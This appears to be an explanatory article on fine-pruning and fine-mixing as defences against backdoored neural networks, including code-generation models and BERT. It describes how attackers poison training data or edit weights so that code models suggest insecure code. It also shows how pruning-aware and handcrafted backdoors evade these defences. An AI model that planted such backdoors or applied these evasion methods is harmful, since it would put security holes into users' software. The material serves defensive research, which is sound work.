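# Fine-pruning and fine-mixing as defences against poisoned neural networks, and how well they work on code-generation models

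## Poisoned networks and how the removal of a backdoor is measured

Fine-pruning and fine-mixing are two methods for repairing a neural network after someone has tampered with its training. The tampering plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the network shows only on inputs with a certain feature. Fine-pruning dates from 2018, when researchers at New York University tested it on networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Fine-mixing followed in 2022 for models that classify text. Researchers have since tried fine-mixing on a large language model and fine-pruning on models that write code, where a backdoor can put a security hole into a programmer's work.

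### Weights, neurons and activations

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each type of traffic sign. The calculation runs through layers of neurons, small units that each output one number, the neuron's activation. To arrive at that number, a neuron multiplies the activations of the previous layer by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, write this for a whole layer as

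$$a_i = \phi_i(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_i$ stands for the activations of layer $i$, $w_i$ for its weights, $b_i$ for its biases and $\phi_i$ for the function. A common choice of function outputs zero for any negative sum and leaves a positive sum as it is. Take a neuron with inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and no bias. Its sum is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so its activation is 0, and Liu and colleagues call it dormant for that input. With an activation above zero it would be active. Activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed once training has ended.

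A training program sets a network's weights by running examples through the network, comparing the outputs with the right answers, and adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce the average error. Because nobody writes the behaviour down as rules, a backdoor exists only as weight values mixed in with all the others, which makes it hard to find by inspection.

Large models are usually trained more than once. Pre-training uses a huge general dataset, and fine-tuning then continues from the resulting weights on a smaller dataset for a particular job. Salesforce's CodeGen, a family of code-writing models, is a typical case. *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes how Salesforce trained it first on mostly ordinary text, then on code in six programming languages, and finally on Python alone, with each stage starting from the previous stage's weights. Reusing weights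 saves a lot of work. In 2017, training an image network from scratch could take weeks on many processors, whereas fine-tuning an existing one often took a few hours on a single processor. This reuse also means that most people who use a model depend on weights and data from somebody else.

### A sticker on a stop sign, and an encryption mode

A backdoor's trigger is the feature that activates it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. They trained a network to classify American traffic signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs, and included in its training data pictures of stop signs with the square, labelled "speed limit". The network's average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the poisoned pictures. It classified stop signs with the square as speed-limit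 signs 90.3% of the time. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In code, the trigger can be a situation that arises naturally. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues studied models that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. A programmer who encrypts data with the common cipher AES has to choose a mode, which determines how AES handles text longer than one block. ECB mode encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks produce identical output, which reveals patterns in the original text. CBC mode avoids this by making the encryption of each block depend on the block before it. In one test file from a music-downloading program, a model based on GPT-2 (an early language model from OpenAI) gave CBC a probability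 of 92.9% and ECB 3.8% before poisoning, and gave ECB 100% afterwards.

The attacker doesn't have to touch the programmer's file. The programmer triggers the code model's backdoor by reaching a line where an encryption mode has to be chosen, whereas the stop-sign backdoor requires someone to put a sticker on the sign. Schuster and colleagues also built a narrower version that worked only in the files of one chosen project, and the 100% figure comes from that version.

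### Tampering with the data or with the weights

Attackers can plant a backdoor by tampering with a model's training data or with the training process itself. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that some researchers use "poisoning" only for attacks on the data, while others use it for both. They call attacks on the data "data poisoning" and attacks on the training process "model poisoning".

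In data poisoning, the attacker adds bad examples to a dataset but does not control the training, which the victim runs with their own software. Code models are vulnerable because their makers collect training files from thousands of public repositories, and the owner of each repository can change its contents. A small share of bad files can be enough. In their main experiments, Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned 160 of 80,000 files, or 0.2%.

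In model poisoning, the attacker alters the weights directly, for instance by fine-tuning a finished model on bad examples and passing it on without disclosing the change. A company that trains models for customers could do this, and so could anyone who controls the server or software plug-in through which a model reaches its users. The victim never has the bad examples, only the weights. Because data poisoning and model poisoning both produce a poisoned model, a defence that works on the weights can in principle be used after either.

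### What the defender has to work with

Liu and colleagues describe the defender as a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and so hands training over to an outside firm. The firm is the attacker, and it may add any number of bad examples to the training data or even set weights by hand. The user gets back a finished model and holds a set of examples that the firm never had access to. The user can then only check the model's accuracy on those examples, and a poisoned model passes this check because none of them contains the trigger.

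With small variations, the experiments on fine-pruning and fine-mixing assume that the defender has a suspect model, full access to its weights, and a modest amount of clean data, meaning examples assumed free of tampering. The defender does not know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one, and cannot train a new model from scratch. In the scenario of Liu and colleagues, the defender supplied the training data and lacks only the computing power. Somebody who downloads a large language model normally lacks both.

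A real defender does not know the trigger, so they cannot measure whether a repair has removed the backdoor, as researchers who planted it themselves can. The defender has to decide how far to take the repair by looking only at the model's ordinary performance. Defenders therefore could not have picked any setting that researchers chose by measuring the backdoor.

### Measuring the backdoor

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the model gives the attacker's chosen answer on 970 of 1,000 test pictures that carry the trigger, the rate is 97%. Liu and colleagues reproduced a face-recognition backdoor and a speech backdoor, which had rates of 100% and 77% before any defence.

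Their traffic-sign backdoor needed a different formula, because there the attacker wanted any wrong answer and not a particular one. For this case they defined the rate as

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{triggered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

where the two quantities are the model's accuracy on triggered and on clean inputs. A model that gets 80% of clean signs and 20% of triggered signs right has a rate of 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 75%. The formula makes allowance for ordinary mistakes, which a plain count of wrong answers would credit to the attacker. It also means that two success rates in the same article may not measure quite the same thing.

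Code models need another variant of the measure because they offer several suggestions, and a programmer may accept any of them. Aghakhani and colleagues use attack@k, the share of test prompts for which at least one of the first k suggestions contains the attacker's insecure code. For each type of vulnerability, they set aside 40 files, cut each one off just before the security-relevant line, and had the model complete it 50 times. If the insecure code appears in the first ten suggestions for 18 of the 40 prompts, attack@10 is 45%. Each prompt accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between defences mean little on a single test of this size.

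Attack@k cannot fall as k increases, so a figure for it is hard to interpret without knowing k. The simplest attack in *TROJANPUZZLE* scored 41.88% at k = 10 and 56.88% at k = 50, averaged over four vulnerabilities and three lengths of training. *TROJANPUZZLE* also repeated the sampling at three temperatures (a setting that controls how varied the suggestions are) and reported the highest of the three rates, which is the cautious choice for judging how much danger remains.

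### Measuring what the model is still good for

Utility, meaning how well a model does its ordinary job, is measured separately. For a classifier, accuracy on clean test data is enough. For a code-completion model, Schuster and colleagues counted how often the top five suggestions included the code the developer had written. This rate was 92.6% before the attacks on individual projects and 91.1% to 91.6% after.

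For models that write whole programs, the usual measure is pass@k, the estimated share of programming problems that at least one of k generated programs solves. A program counts as a solution if it passes every test that comes with the problem. HumanEval, a widely used set, has 164 such problems in Python. Generating just k programs per problem and checking whether one passes gives an unsteady estimate, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced a better one. The tester generates a larger number n of programs, counts the c that pass, and works out how likely a random draw of k from the n is to contain at least one of them:

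$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The result is then averaged over all problems. If a model writes four programs for a problem and one passes, three of the six possible pairs leave out the passing program, so pass@2 for that problem is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Treating the k draws as independent gives too low an estimate of pass@k. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an example in which 50 of 200 programs pass, and puts pass@10 at about 0.94. That matches the estimate that assumes independence (1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.944), whereas the exact formula gives 0.948. The difference is small here, but a test for a small loss of utility should use the exact formula to avoid this error.

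Perplexity is easier to measure, because it doesn't require running any programs. It measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If those probabilities were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had given equal probability to four possible tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. Aghakhani and colleagues computed it on 10,000 Python files and also used HumanEval. Using both is sensible, because a model can predict most tokens about as well as before and still write more programs that fail.

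### Two numbers and a baseline

A low attack success rate doesn't by itself show that a defence has worked. If the traffic-sign network were changed to label every picture "warning", it would never mistake a stop sign for a speed limit, but it would be useless. Similarly, a code model that produces gibberish has an attack@k of zero. Good utility doesn't show that the backdoor is gone either, because attackers take care to preserve it. One of the poisoned networks in *BadNets* had an error of 0.48% on clean handwritten digits, against 0.50% for the unpoisoned network, but misclassified more than 99% of the digits that carried the trigger.

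So a defence needs both numbers, taken on the model after the repair. Fendley and colleagues express the part about the backdoor as

$$\mathcal{P}_\delta = \text{ASR}(\delta(M_p))$$

where $M_p$ is the poisoned model, $\delta$ is whatever the defender does to it, and ASR is the attack success rate. They call this quantity persistence. A defence has worked if persistence is low and the utility of $\delta(M_p)$ is close to what it was.

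A defence should aim for the rate at which an unpoisoned model makes the same mistakes on triggered inputs, which is often above zero. An unpoisoned model can misread a sign because a sticker covers part of it, and a code model can learn insecure habits from public code. Aghakhani and colleagues tested their CodeGen model before poisoning it and found none of the targeted insecure code for two of the four vulnerabilities. But the model already scored 12.5% at k = 10 for a flaw that exposes files outside the intended folder, and 2.5% at k = 10 and 10% at k = 50 for a flaw in database queries. A defence that brings the score for the file flaw back down to 12.5% at k = 10 has removed everything the attacker added.

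The traffic-sign experiments show the same thing in more detail. Gu and colleagues trained one clean network and one poisoned network on American signs, this time with a backdoor that caused random wrong answers. They then retrained the last layers of both on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a user might do to adapt a downloaded model. The last column below gives the result of applying Liu and colleagues' formula to the accuracies that Gu and colleagues report.

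| Network | Accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, signs with sticker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, never poisoned | 90.0% | 82.0% | 8.9% |
| American, poisoned | 86.4% | 1.3% | 98.5% |
| Swedish, from the never-poisoned network | 72.7% | 70.2% | 3.4% |
| Swedish, from the poisoned network | 74.9% | 61.6% | 17.8% |

The sticker alone lowers the honest American network's accuracy by eight percentage points, so the formula gives an attack success rate of almost 9% even though there was no attack. Retraining on Swedish signs greatly weakened the backdoor, but the attack success rate remained well above the honest Swedish network's 3.4%. This is the fair comparison because both Swedish networks went through the same retraining. It puts the remaining backdoor at about 14 percentage points, whereas a comparison with the honest American network would have put it at about 9.

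### Repair and filtering

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni et al., 2025) classes fine-pruning and fine-mixing as model reconstruction and repairment, in which the defender changes the weights of the suspect model. Other defences leave the weights unchanged and filter either the training data or the model's inputs. Filtering the training data removes suspicious examples before training begins, but it requires having the data and does nothing against an attacker who altered the weights directly. Input filtering happens while the model is in use. ONION, a well-known input filter, deletes words that make a sentence less fluent, because an odd word may be a trigger. Input filtering leaves the backdoor in the model, so the filter has to catch the trigger every time.

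Such filters have little to detect in code completion, where the trigger may be a normal line that every programmer in the field has to write. Repairing the model does not depend on recognising the trigger. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean data, and fine-mixing restores some of the weights from before the suspect fine-tuning. Both then fine-tune the model on clean data.

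## Fine-pruning on face, speech and traffic-sign networks (2018)

Fine-pruning depends on the assumption that a backdoor sits in neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. A network that classifies ordinary inputs well and also responds to a trigger must have had spare capacity, which Liu and colleagues expected the backdoor to occupy. If they were right, a defender could run clean data through the network, delete the neurons that stayed dormant, and remove the backdoor without losing much else.

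### Neurons that fire only for the trigger

The evidence for this came from the traffic-sign experiments in *BadNets*, where Gu and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of a poisoned network. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. They averaged the layer's activations separately over clean signs and over signs with the sticker. Three groups of neurons fired only when the sticker was there, and the other neurons behaved the same with or without it.

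They also checked that these neurons mattered. After they amplified the input to the three groups twentyfold and retrained the network on Swedish signs, its accuracy on signs with the sticker was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the amplification. Accuracy on clean signs fell less, from 74.9% to 68.3%.

Liu and colleagues found the same separation in two more networks. One, called DeepID, identified 1,283 people from photographs. Its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, which made the network identify any wearer as one chosen person. They planted this backdoor by adding the sunglasses to the faces of 180 people in the training data. The other network recognised spoken digits. A noise pattern in the recording raised its answer by one, with 9 becoming 0. Its training data held 3,000 clean recordings and 300 poisoned ones. For the traffic-sign network, they added a poisoned copy of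 each of the 6,889 training pictures and gave each copy a random wrong label.

### The procedure on a layer of ten neurons

Fine-pruning has four steps:

1. Run the clean data through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average and measure the network's accuracy on clean data again.
3. Go on removing neurons, always the least active one left, until accuracy falls below a limit chosen beforehand.
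4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because a network's later layers use few neurons to encode each feature, and removing a neuron there has more effect on the output. "Neuron" here means one filter's whole output map, so removing a neuron removes that map from the layer. The speech and traffic-sign networks each have 256 neurons in this layer.

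An invented layer of ten neurons, A to J, shows how this works. The network starts with 98% accuracy and a backdoor that succeeds every time, and the defender will stop pruning once accuracy drops below 94%. The defender can see the clean activations and the accuracy, but only someone who knows the trigger could fill in the columns about it.

| Neuron, in order of removal | Average activation, clean inputs | Average activation, triggered inputs | Accuracy after removal | Attack success rate after removal |
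|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98% | 100% |
| H | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98% | 100% |
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% | 100% |
| F | 0.02 | 3.10 | 98% | 55% |
| J | 0.03 | 2.70 | 98% | 4% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 97% | 4% |
| G | 0.50 | 0.40 | 96% | 3% |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 93% | 3% |
| I | 1.40 | 1.30 | not removed | |
| E | 2.20 | 2.10 | not removed | |

Liu and colleagues observed roughly three phases in real networks, which the table imitates. Removing D, H and A changes nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activate them. F and J respond to the trigger but hardly at all to clean inputs, so pruning them removes the backdoor without reducing accuracy. From B onwards, pruning removes neurons that the network uses on clean inputs, so accuracy starts to fall. After C, the defender stops pruning and fine-tunes the network to recover the lost accuracy.

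The defender can't tell when the second phase begins or ends, because accuracy stays at 98% throughout. The only usable signal is the loss of accuracy in the third phase, so the stopping rule makes the defender prune past the point where the backdoor should be gone. This assumes that backdoor neurons come before useful ones in the pruning order.

### Pruning without fine-tuning

In the three real networks, the attack success rate dropped sharply once Liu and colleagues had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer, while accuracy on clean inputs was still close to its original level. They then tested a rule that a defender could follow, stopping the pruning when accuracy had fallen by more than 4 percentage points. Under this rule, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for the face backdoor, from 77% to 13% for the speech backdoor, and from 98% to 35% for the traffic-sign backdoor.

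Pruning also needs far less computing than training, because the defender only has to run the network on clean data, and it takes no special skill. But losing 4 points of accuracy is a real drawback, and a third of the traffic-sign backdoor remained. Nothing in the method shows that 4 points is the right limit for another network.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

A defender with more computing power could skip the pruning and just fine-tune the suspect network on clean data. The argument against this comes from the way training changes weights. For a weight $w$ that multiplies an input $x$ to a neuron, each step of training makes the change

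$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\;\phi'(z)\;x$$

where $L$ is the error on the training examples, $\eta$ a small step size, $z$ the neuron's sum and $a = \phi(z)$ its activation. For negative sums the function $\phi$ in these networks, called the ReLU, is flat at zero, so its slope $\phi'(z)$ is zero too. If the sum is negative for every clean example, the whole product is zero and the weight stays as it was. The weights that lead out of the neuron don't change either, because their gradient contains the factor $a$, which is also zero.

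In theory, fine-tuning does not change a neuron that is dormant on all clean data, so that neuron's part of the backdoor survives. Pruning removes these neurons, which is why Liu and colleagues regard pruning and fine-tuning as complementary.

### A backdoor on the neurons that do the ordinary work

An attacker who expects pruning can evade it. In the pruning-aware attack built by Liu and colleagues, the attacker controls training and makes one small group of neurons handle both clean and triggered inputs. The remaining neurons are decoys that stay dormant on every input, so the defender prunes them first. In the invented layer, the backdoor would be in I and E, which the defender never prunes.

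The same neurons can handle both clean and triggered inputs because activations vary in strength. A neuron may fire moderately for a clean input and very strongly for a triggered one, or the trigger may suppress neurons that would normally be active. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the layer were dormant for both clean and triggered inputs. The attack confined activity for both kinds of input to about 3% of the neurons in the traffic-sign network and 15% in the speech network.

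Pruning alone then failed. On the face network, the backdoor kept working until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%. On the speech network, reducing the backdoor's success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55 points, compared with 4 points against the ordinary attack. On the traffic-sign network, the backdoor's success rate stayed high no matter how much pruning reduced accuracy.

This attack places the backdoor in neurons that also respond to clean inputs. Those neurons have nonzero gradients during fine-tuning, so their weights change, which is why Liu and colleagues expected fine-tuning to work against the attack. Pruning would remove a backdoor placed on dormant neurons instead, so a defender who did both would cover either case.

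The pruning-aware attack requires the attacker to control the training process. Someone who can only add poisoned examples to a public dataset can't choose which neurons the victim's training will use.

### Results for both attacks and both defences

Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning and fine-pruning on all three networks. Each cell below gives the accuracy on clean inputs, then the attack success rate.

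| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, ordinary | 97.8%, 100.0% | 97.8%, 0.0% | 97.8%, 0.0% |
| Face, pruning-aware | 97.4%, 99.8% | 97.8%, 0.0% | 97.7%, 0.0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0%, 77.0% | 99.0%, 43.5% | 98.8%, 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8%, 78.0% | 98.8%, 52.0% | 98.6%, 0.0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9%, 99.1% | 85.7%, 92.1% | 87.3%, 28.8% |
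| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0%, 89.9% | 87.2%, 41.9% | 87.4%, 36.6% |

Fine-pruning removed the face and speech backdoors almost completely and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. On traffic signs, accuracy rose by 2.4 points after the ordinary attack and 5.4 after the pruning-aware one, probably because those networks had not been fully trained. Fine-tuning finished within minutes on a cluster of fast graphics processors, and within an hour in the slowest case that Liu and colleagues mention. By comparison, training AlexNet, the design behind the speech network, from scratch can take more than six days.

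The traffic-sign figures are much worse, but there any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. By the formula for such attacks, a 28.8% success rate means the repaired network classified about 62% of the stickered signs correctly, up from less than 1% before the repair, compared with 87% of clean signs. If the clean American network's 8.9% in *BadNets* is a fair baseline here, roughly 20 percentage points of the ordinary backdoor's success rate and 28 points of the pruning-aware backdoor's remained after fine-pruning.

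### Which defence to choose when the attacker can choose too

Liu and colleagues treat the choice of defence as a game. The defender's payoff, which they call "utility", is accuracy on clean inputs minus the attack success rate, and the attacker's payoff is the negative of this. They report the payoffs for the speech network. The table below shows payoffs for all three networks, calculated from the results above.

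| Network and defence | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, fine-tuning | 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555 | 0.988 − 0.520 = 0.468 |
| Speech, fine-pruning | 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968 | 0.986 − 0.000 = 0.986 |
| Traffic signs, fine-tuning | 0.857 − 0.921 = −0.064 | 0.872 − 0.419 = 0.453 |
| Traffic signs, fine-pruning | 0.873 − 0.288 = 0.585 | 0.874 − 0.366 = 0.508 |
| Face, fine-tuning | 0.978 − 0.000 = 0.978 | 0.978 − 0.000 = 0.978 |
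| Face, fine-pruning | 0.978 − 0.000 = 0.978 | 0.977 − 0.000 = 0.977 |

On speech and traffic signs, fine-pruning gives the defender a higher payoff than fine-tuning against both attacks. On faces, the two defences tie against the ordinary attack, and fine-tuning leads by a negligible 0.001 against the pruning-aware attack. Fine-pruning is therefore the better choice for a defender who doesn't know which attack was used.

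The table only partly supports the accompanying argument. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against a pruning-aware attacker, and that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should go back to the ordinary attack. The traffic-sign payoffs support the second claim, but the speech payoffs contradict both. The pruning-aware speech attack succeeded 52% of the time after fine-tuning and 0% after fine-pruning. An attacker who expected fine-tuning would also do better with the pruning-aware attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 0.468, than with the ordinary one, which gives 0.555.

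### How much the dormant neurons explain

If backdoors sat in dormant neurons, fine-tuning alone should fail against the ordinary attack and work against the pruning-aware one. Only the traffic-sign network follows this pattern, with the ordinary attack succeeding 92.1% of the time after fine-tuning and the pruning-aware attack 41.9%. On the face network, fine-tuning removed the ordinary backdoor completely, which couldn't happen if all of it sat in neurons whose weights never change. On the speech network, fine-tuning worked slightly less well against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one.

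Researchers found that backdoor neurons in other networks were still weakly active on clean inputs. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), which introduced a method for reconstructing an unknown trigger, examined the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the trigger in six poisoned image classifiers. The backdoor still worked when every other neuron in that layer was switched off. On clean images, these neurons fired at between 9% and 25% of their average level on triggered images. Neurons like these get some gradient from clean data, and pruning by clean activity may not remove them first.

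*Neural Cleanse* tested fine-tuning on clean images against six backdoored networks. In the four poisoned through their training data, as in *BadNets*, the backdoors still succeeded 93% to 96% of the time. In the other two, where the attacker had retuned a few specific neurons, the success rate fell to 11% and 0%. One of the four data-poisoned networks was a face classifier trained on pictures from YouTube, like Liu and colleagues' network, but its backdoor success rate was still 95.1% after fine-tuning, while theirs had dropped to zero. The length of the fine-tuning may explain some of this difference, since *Neural Cleanse* ran through the clean data once and Liu and colleagues continued until the network stopped improving.

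*Neural Cleanse* does support pruning in the last convolutional layer. When the researchers ranked its neurons by their response to the reconstructed trigger, removing at most 8% of them brought the attack success rate below 1% in all four networks poisoned through their data, and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points. Liu and colleagues had to remove 68% or more. The networks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that low activity on clean data is a rough guide to which neurons carry a backdoor. A defender who uses it also deletes many harmless neurons.

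The reasoning about fine-tuning also has a gap, because a weight that can change won't necessarily change in a way that weakens the backdoor. Clean data contains no triggers, so it doesn't show the training program that the network responds to them wrongly. If the network already classifies the clean data almost perfectly, there is little error to correct and the weights hardly change.

A much larger set of experiments suggests that this limit is real. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 11,492 combinations of attack and defence, including fine-pruning, on image classifiers. For fine-pruning and three related defences, the attack's success rate after the repair first rose as the attacker poisoned more of the training data, then fell steeply. Wu, Chen and colleagues examined one case of plain fine-tuning to find out why. With 5% of the data poisoned, the network classified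 99% of the defender's clean examples correctly before the repair, and fine-tuning barely changed its activations. With 10% poisoned, it classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more. The heavier poisoning had damaged the network's ordinary performance, and repairing that damage disturbed the backdoor.

This may explain the odd speech result. Pruning until accuracy falls by several points creates errors on clean data, and fine-tuning then has to rebuild part of what the network had learned. That could erase a backdoor on active neurons even though the pruning removed only decoys, which would account for the difference between 52% and 0% on the pruning-aware speech network. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation against theirs.

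The 2018 attacks look fairly easy to repair because they poisoned a large share of the training data: about 9% of the speech recordings, half of the traffic-sign pictures, and the pictures of 14% of the people in the face data. Wu and colleagues tested shares from 0.1% to 10% and found that this kind of defence did best at the high end of that range, and the 2018 attacks were at or above that end.

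### Backdoors written directly into the weights

Fine-tuning continues training from existing weights, and in Liu and colleagues' scenario the attacker supplies those weights. For the backdoor to survive, the supplied weights must be close to a set that has low error on clean data and still contains the backdoor. Liu and colleagues did not claim to have ruled this out, and had no proof that such weights can't be found. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise must eventually erase everything, including the backdoor, but they left open how much it would take.

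Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can find the filters a defender would prune, those with low activity on clean inputs, without any poisoned training data. They avoided these filters and edited the weights of finished image classifiers directly. They then fine-pruned both these networks and networks with ordinary poisoned backdoors until accuracy had dropped by 5 points. The tests used photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and small pictures of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), with several trigger patterns.

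| Dataset and trigger | Success rate after fine-pruning, poisoned data | Success rate after fine-pruning, edited weights |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 69% | 96% |
| SVHN, random pattern | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, square | 95% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 98% | 81% |

The edited backdoors kept a success rate of at least 81%. The results for poisoned data are at least as damaging to fine-pruning, although Hong and colleagues present its failure as one against a new kind of attack. Poisoning produced ordinary backdoors, which fine-pruning was designed to remove, and on CIFAR-10 they survived better than the edited ones. Hong and colleagues poisoned 5% to 20% of the training data, so light poisoning can't be the reason. Fine-tuning probably contributed little to these figures, because the models in this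 test had lost 5 points of accuracy, whereas fine-tuning in 2018 had restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Even so, the success rates are far above the 0%, 13% and 35% that pruning alone left in 2018.

Fine-tuning alone did no better against the edited weights. After five passes through the clean data, the success rate was still at least 88%, because Hong and colleagues had edited the weights so that clean inputs barely activated the important neurons near the output. The gradient argument from 2018 applies here too, but this time the attacker exploits it deliberately. Adding random noise to the weights without fine-tuning left the backdoors more than 98% effective.

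The two groups draw opposite conclusions from comparing neural networks with ordinary software. Liu and colleagues found it remarkable that a backdoor in a network could be removed automatically, because nobody can automatically rewrite a program's functions to leave out the hidden parts, while a defender can partly retrain a network with little computation. Hong and colleagues answer that an attacker who can freely set millions of weights is much like one who supplies a compiled program, and that no automatic tool will find every backdoor in either. They would rather have the outside firm prove mathematically that it trained the network as agreed, though they admit that this isn't yet practical. Their argument assumes that the attacker has access to the weights. It applies less to an attacker who can only contribute training data, though the first column of their results is not encouraging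 for the defender in that case either.

### Other targets and other kinds of network

All three networks were convolutional and used the ReLU function, and Liu and colleagues said they could not be sure the defence would work on other kinds of network. The type of backdoor may also matter. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) argues that fine-pruning's assumption fails when the attacker's chosen output depends on the input's true class, because the network must first recognise that class with its normal neurons. The speech backdoor was of this type, since it turned each digit into the next one. After pruning alone, the speech attack still succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 0% for the face attack, but fine-pruning reduced this to 2%, so the objection does not hold as a general rule.

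Most language and code models are transformers, which alternate layers that combine information from different parts of the input with layers of ordinary neurons, called feed-forward layers. Fine-pruning has had mixed results on transformers outside language. *CatBack* (2025) tested it on two transformers that classify rows of data tables, pruning up to 90% of the feed-forward neurons and then fine-tuning. Fine-pruning removed the backdoor from one model on smaller two-class tasks but not on large datasets, and the attack kept a high success rate on the other model. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) tested an image transformer with a backdoor built into its weights. Pruning only 3.5% of the feed-forward neurons lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 74.4%. This reached the permitted loss in accuracy, and the backdoor neurons, which were active on clean images, had not been removed.

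A limit of 4 or 5 points therefore allowed most of a layer to be removed in the 2018 networks, but hardly any neurons in this one. Researchers also changed the procedure when they applied fine-pruning to language models. Those who tested it on CodeGen in 2024 adapted the pruning to a transformer, and the "fine-pruning" used as a baseline for fine-mixing on the text model BERT in 2022 was a different method from the one described here.

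## Fine-mixing on BERT text classifiers (2022)

Fine-pruning deletes part of a suspect network and then uses clean data to repair the damage. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned language model often has another option, because the general model it was built from is also available. BERT, a transformer that Google released for others to fine-tune, is a typical case, since anyone can download its original weights, which predate the suspect fine-tuning. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put some of the original weights back into the suspect model and then fine-tuned the result on clean data.

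The defender wants a text classifier, such as one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, but lacks the full training set or the computing power to fine-tune BERT on it. So the defender downloads a finished classifier from a stranger, who may have fine-tuned BERT on poisoned data. The defender has the official BERT weights and a few dozen clean examples to repair it with.

### Mixing ten weights

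The mixing step takes each weight from one of the two models:

$$w_{\text{mix}} = w_{\text{pre}} \odot (1 - m) + w_B \odot m$$

Here $w_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the pre-trained weights, $w_B$ for the suspect model's weights, and $\odot$ for element-wise multiplication. The mask $m$ has one entry for each weight, where 1 keeps the suspect weight and 0 restores the pre-trained one. The reserve ratio $\rho$ is the share of ones, and the standard version of the method chooses their positions at random.

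The invented example below has ten weights and a reserve ratio of 0.2, so the mask keeps two of the suspect model's weights. Suppose the attacker's training changed weights 4 and 7 a lot, and the backdoor depends on both. The last column shows pruning with the same mask, which Zhang and colleagues write as $w_B \odot m$.

| Weight | Pre-trained | Suspect | Mask | Mixed | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
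| 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.50 | −0.47 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.33 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.26 | −0.31 | 0 | −0.26 | 0 |

The draw kept weight 7 but restored weight 4, which breaks this backdoor. Only one of the 45 possible pairs would have kept both. The mixed model is also close to a working language model because eight of its weights are exactly BERT's, whereas the pruned model has lost eight weights.

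Mixing also damages what the suspect model had learned about its ordinary task, so the second step fine-tunes all the weights on the clean examples. Because these examples never contain the trigger, fine-tuning can restore the model's performance on the task without restoring its response to the trigger.

### Which way the reserve ratio runs

Zhang and colleagues describe the reserve ratio in two contradictory ways. They define it as the share of weights kept from the suspect model, as above. Later on the same page, they treat it as the share taken from the pre-trained model and write that a higher ratio removes more of the backdoor and lowers accuracy more.

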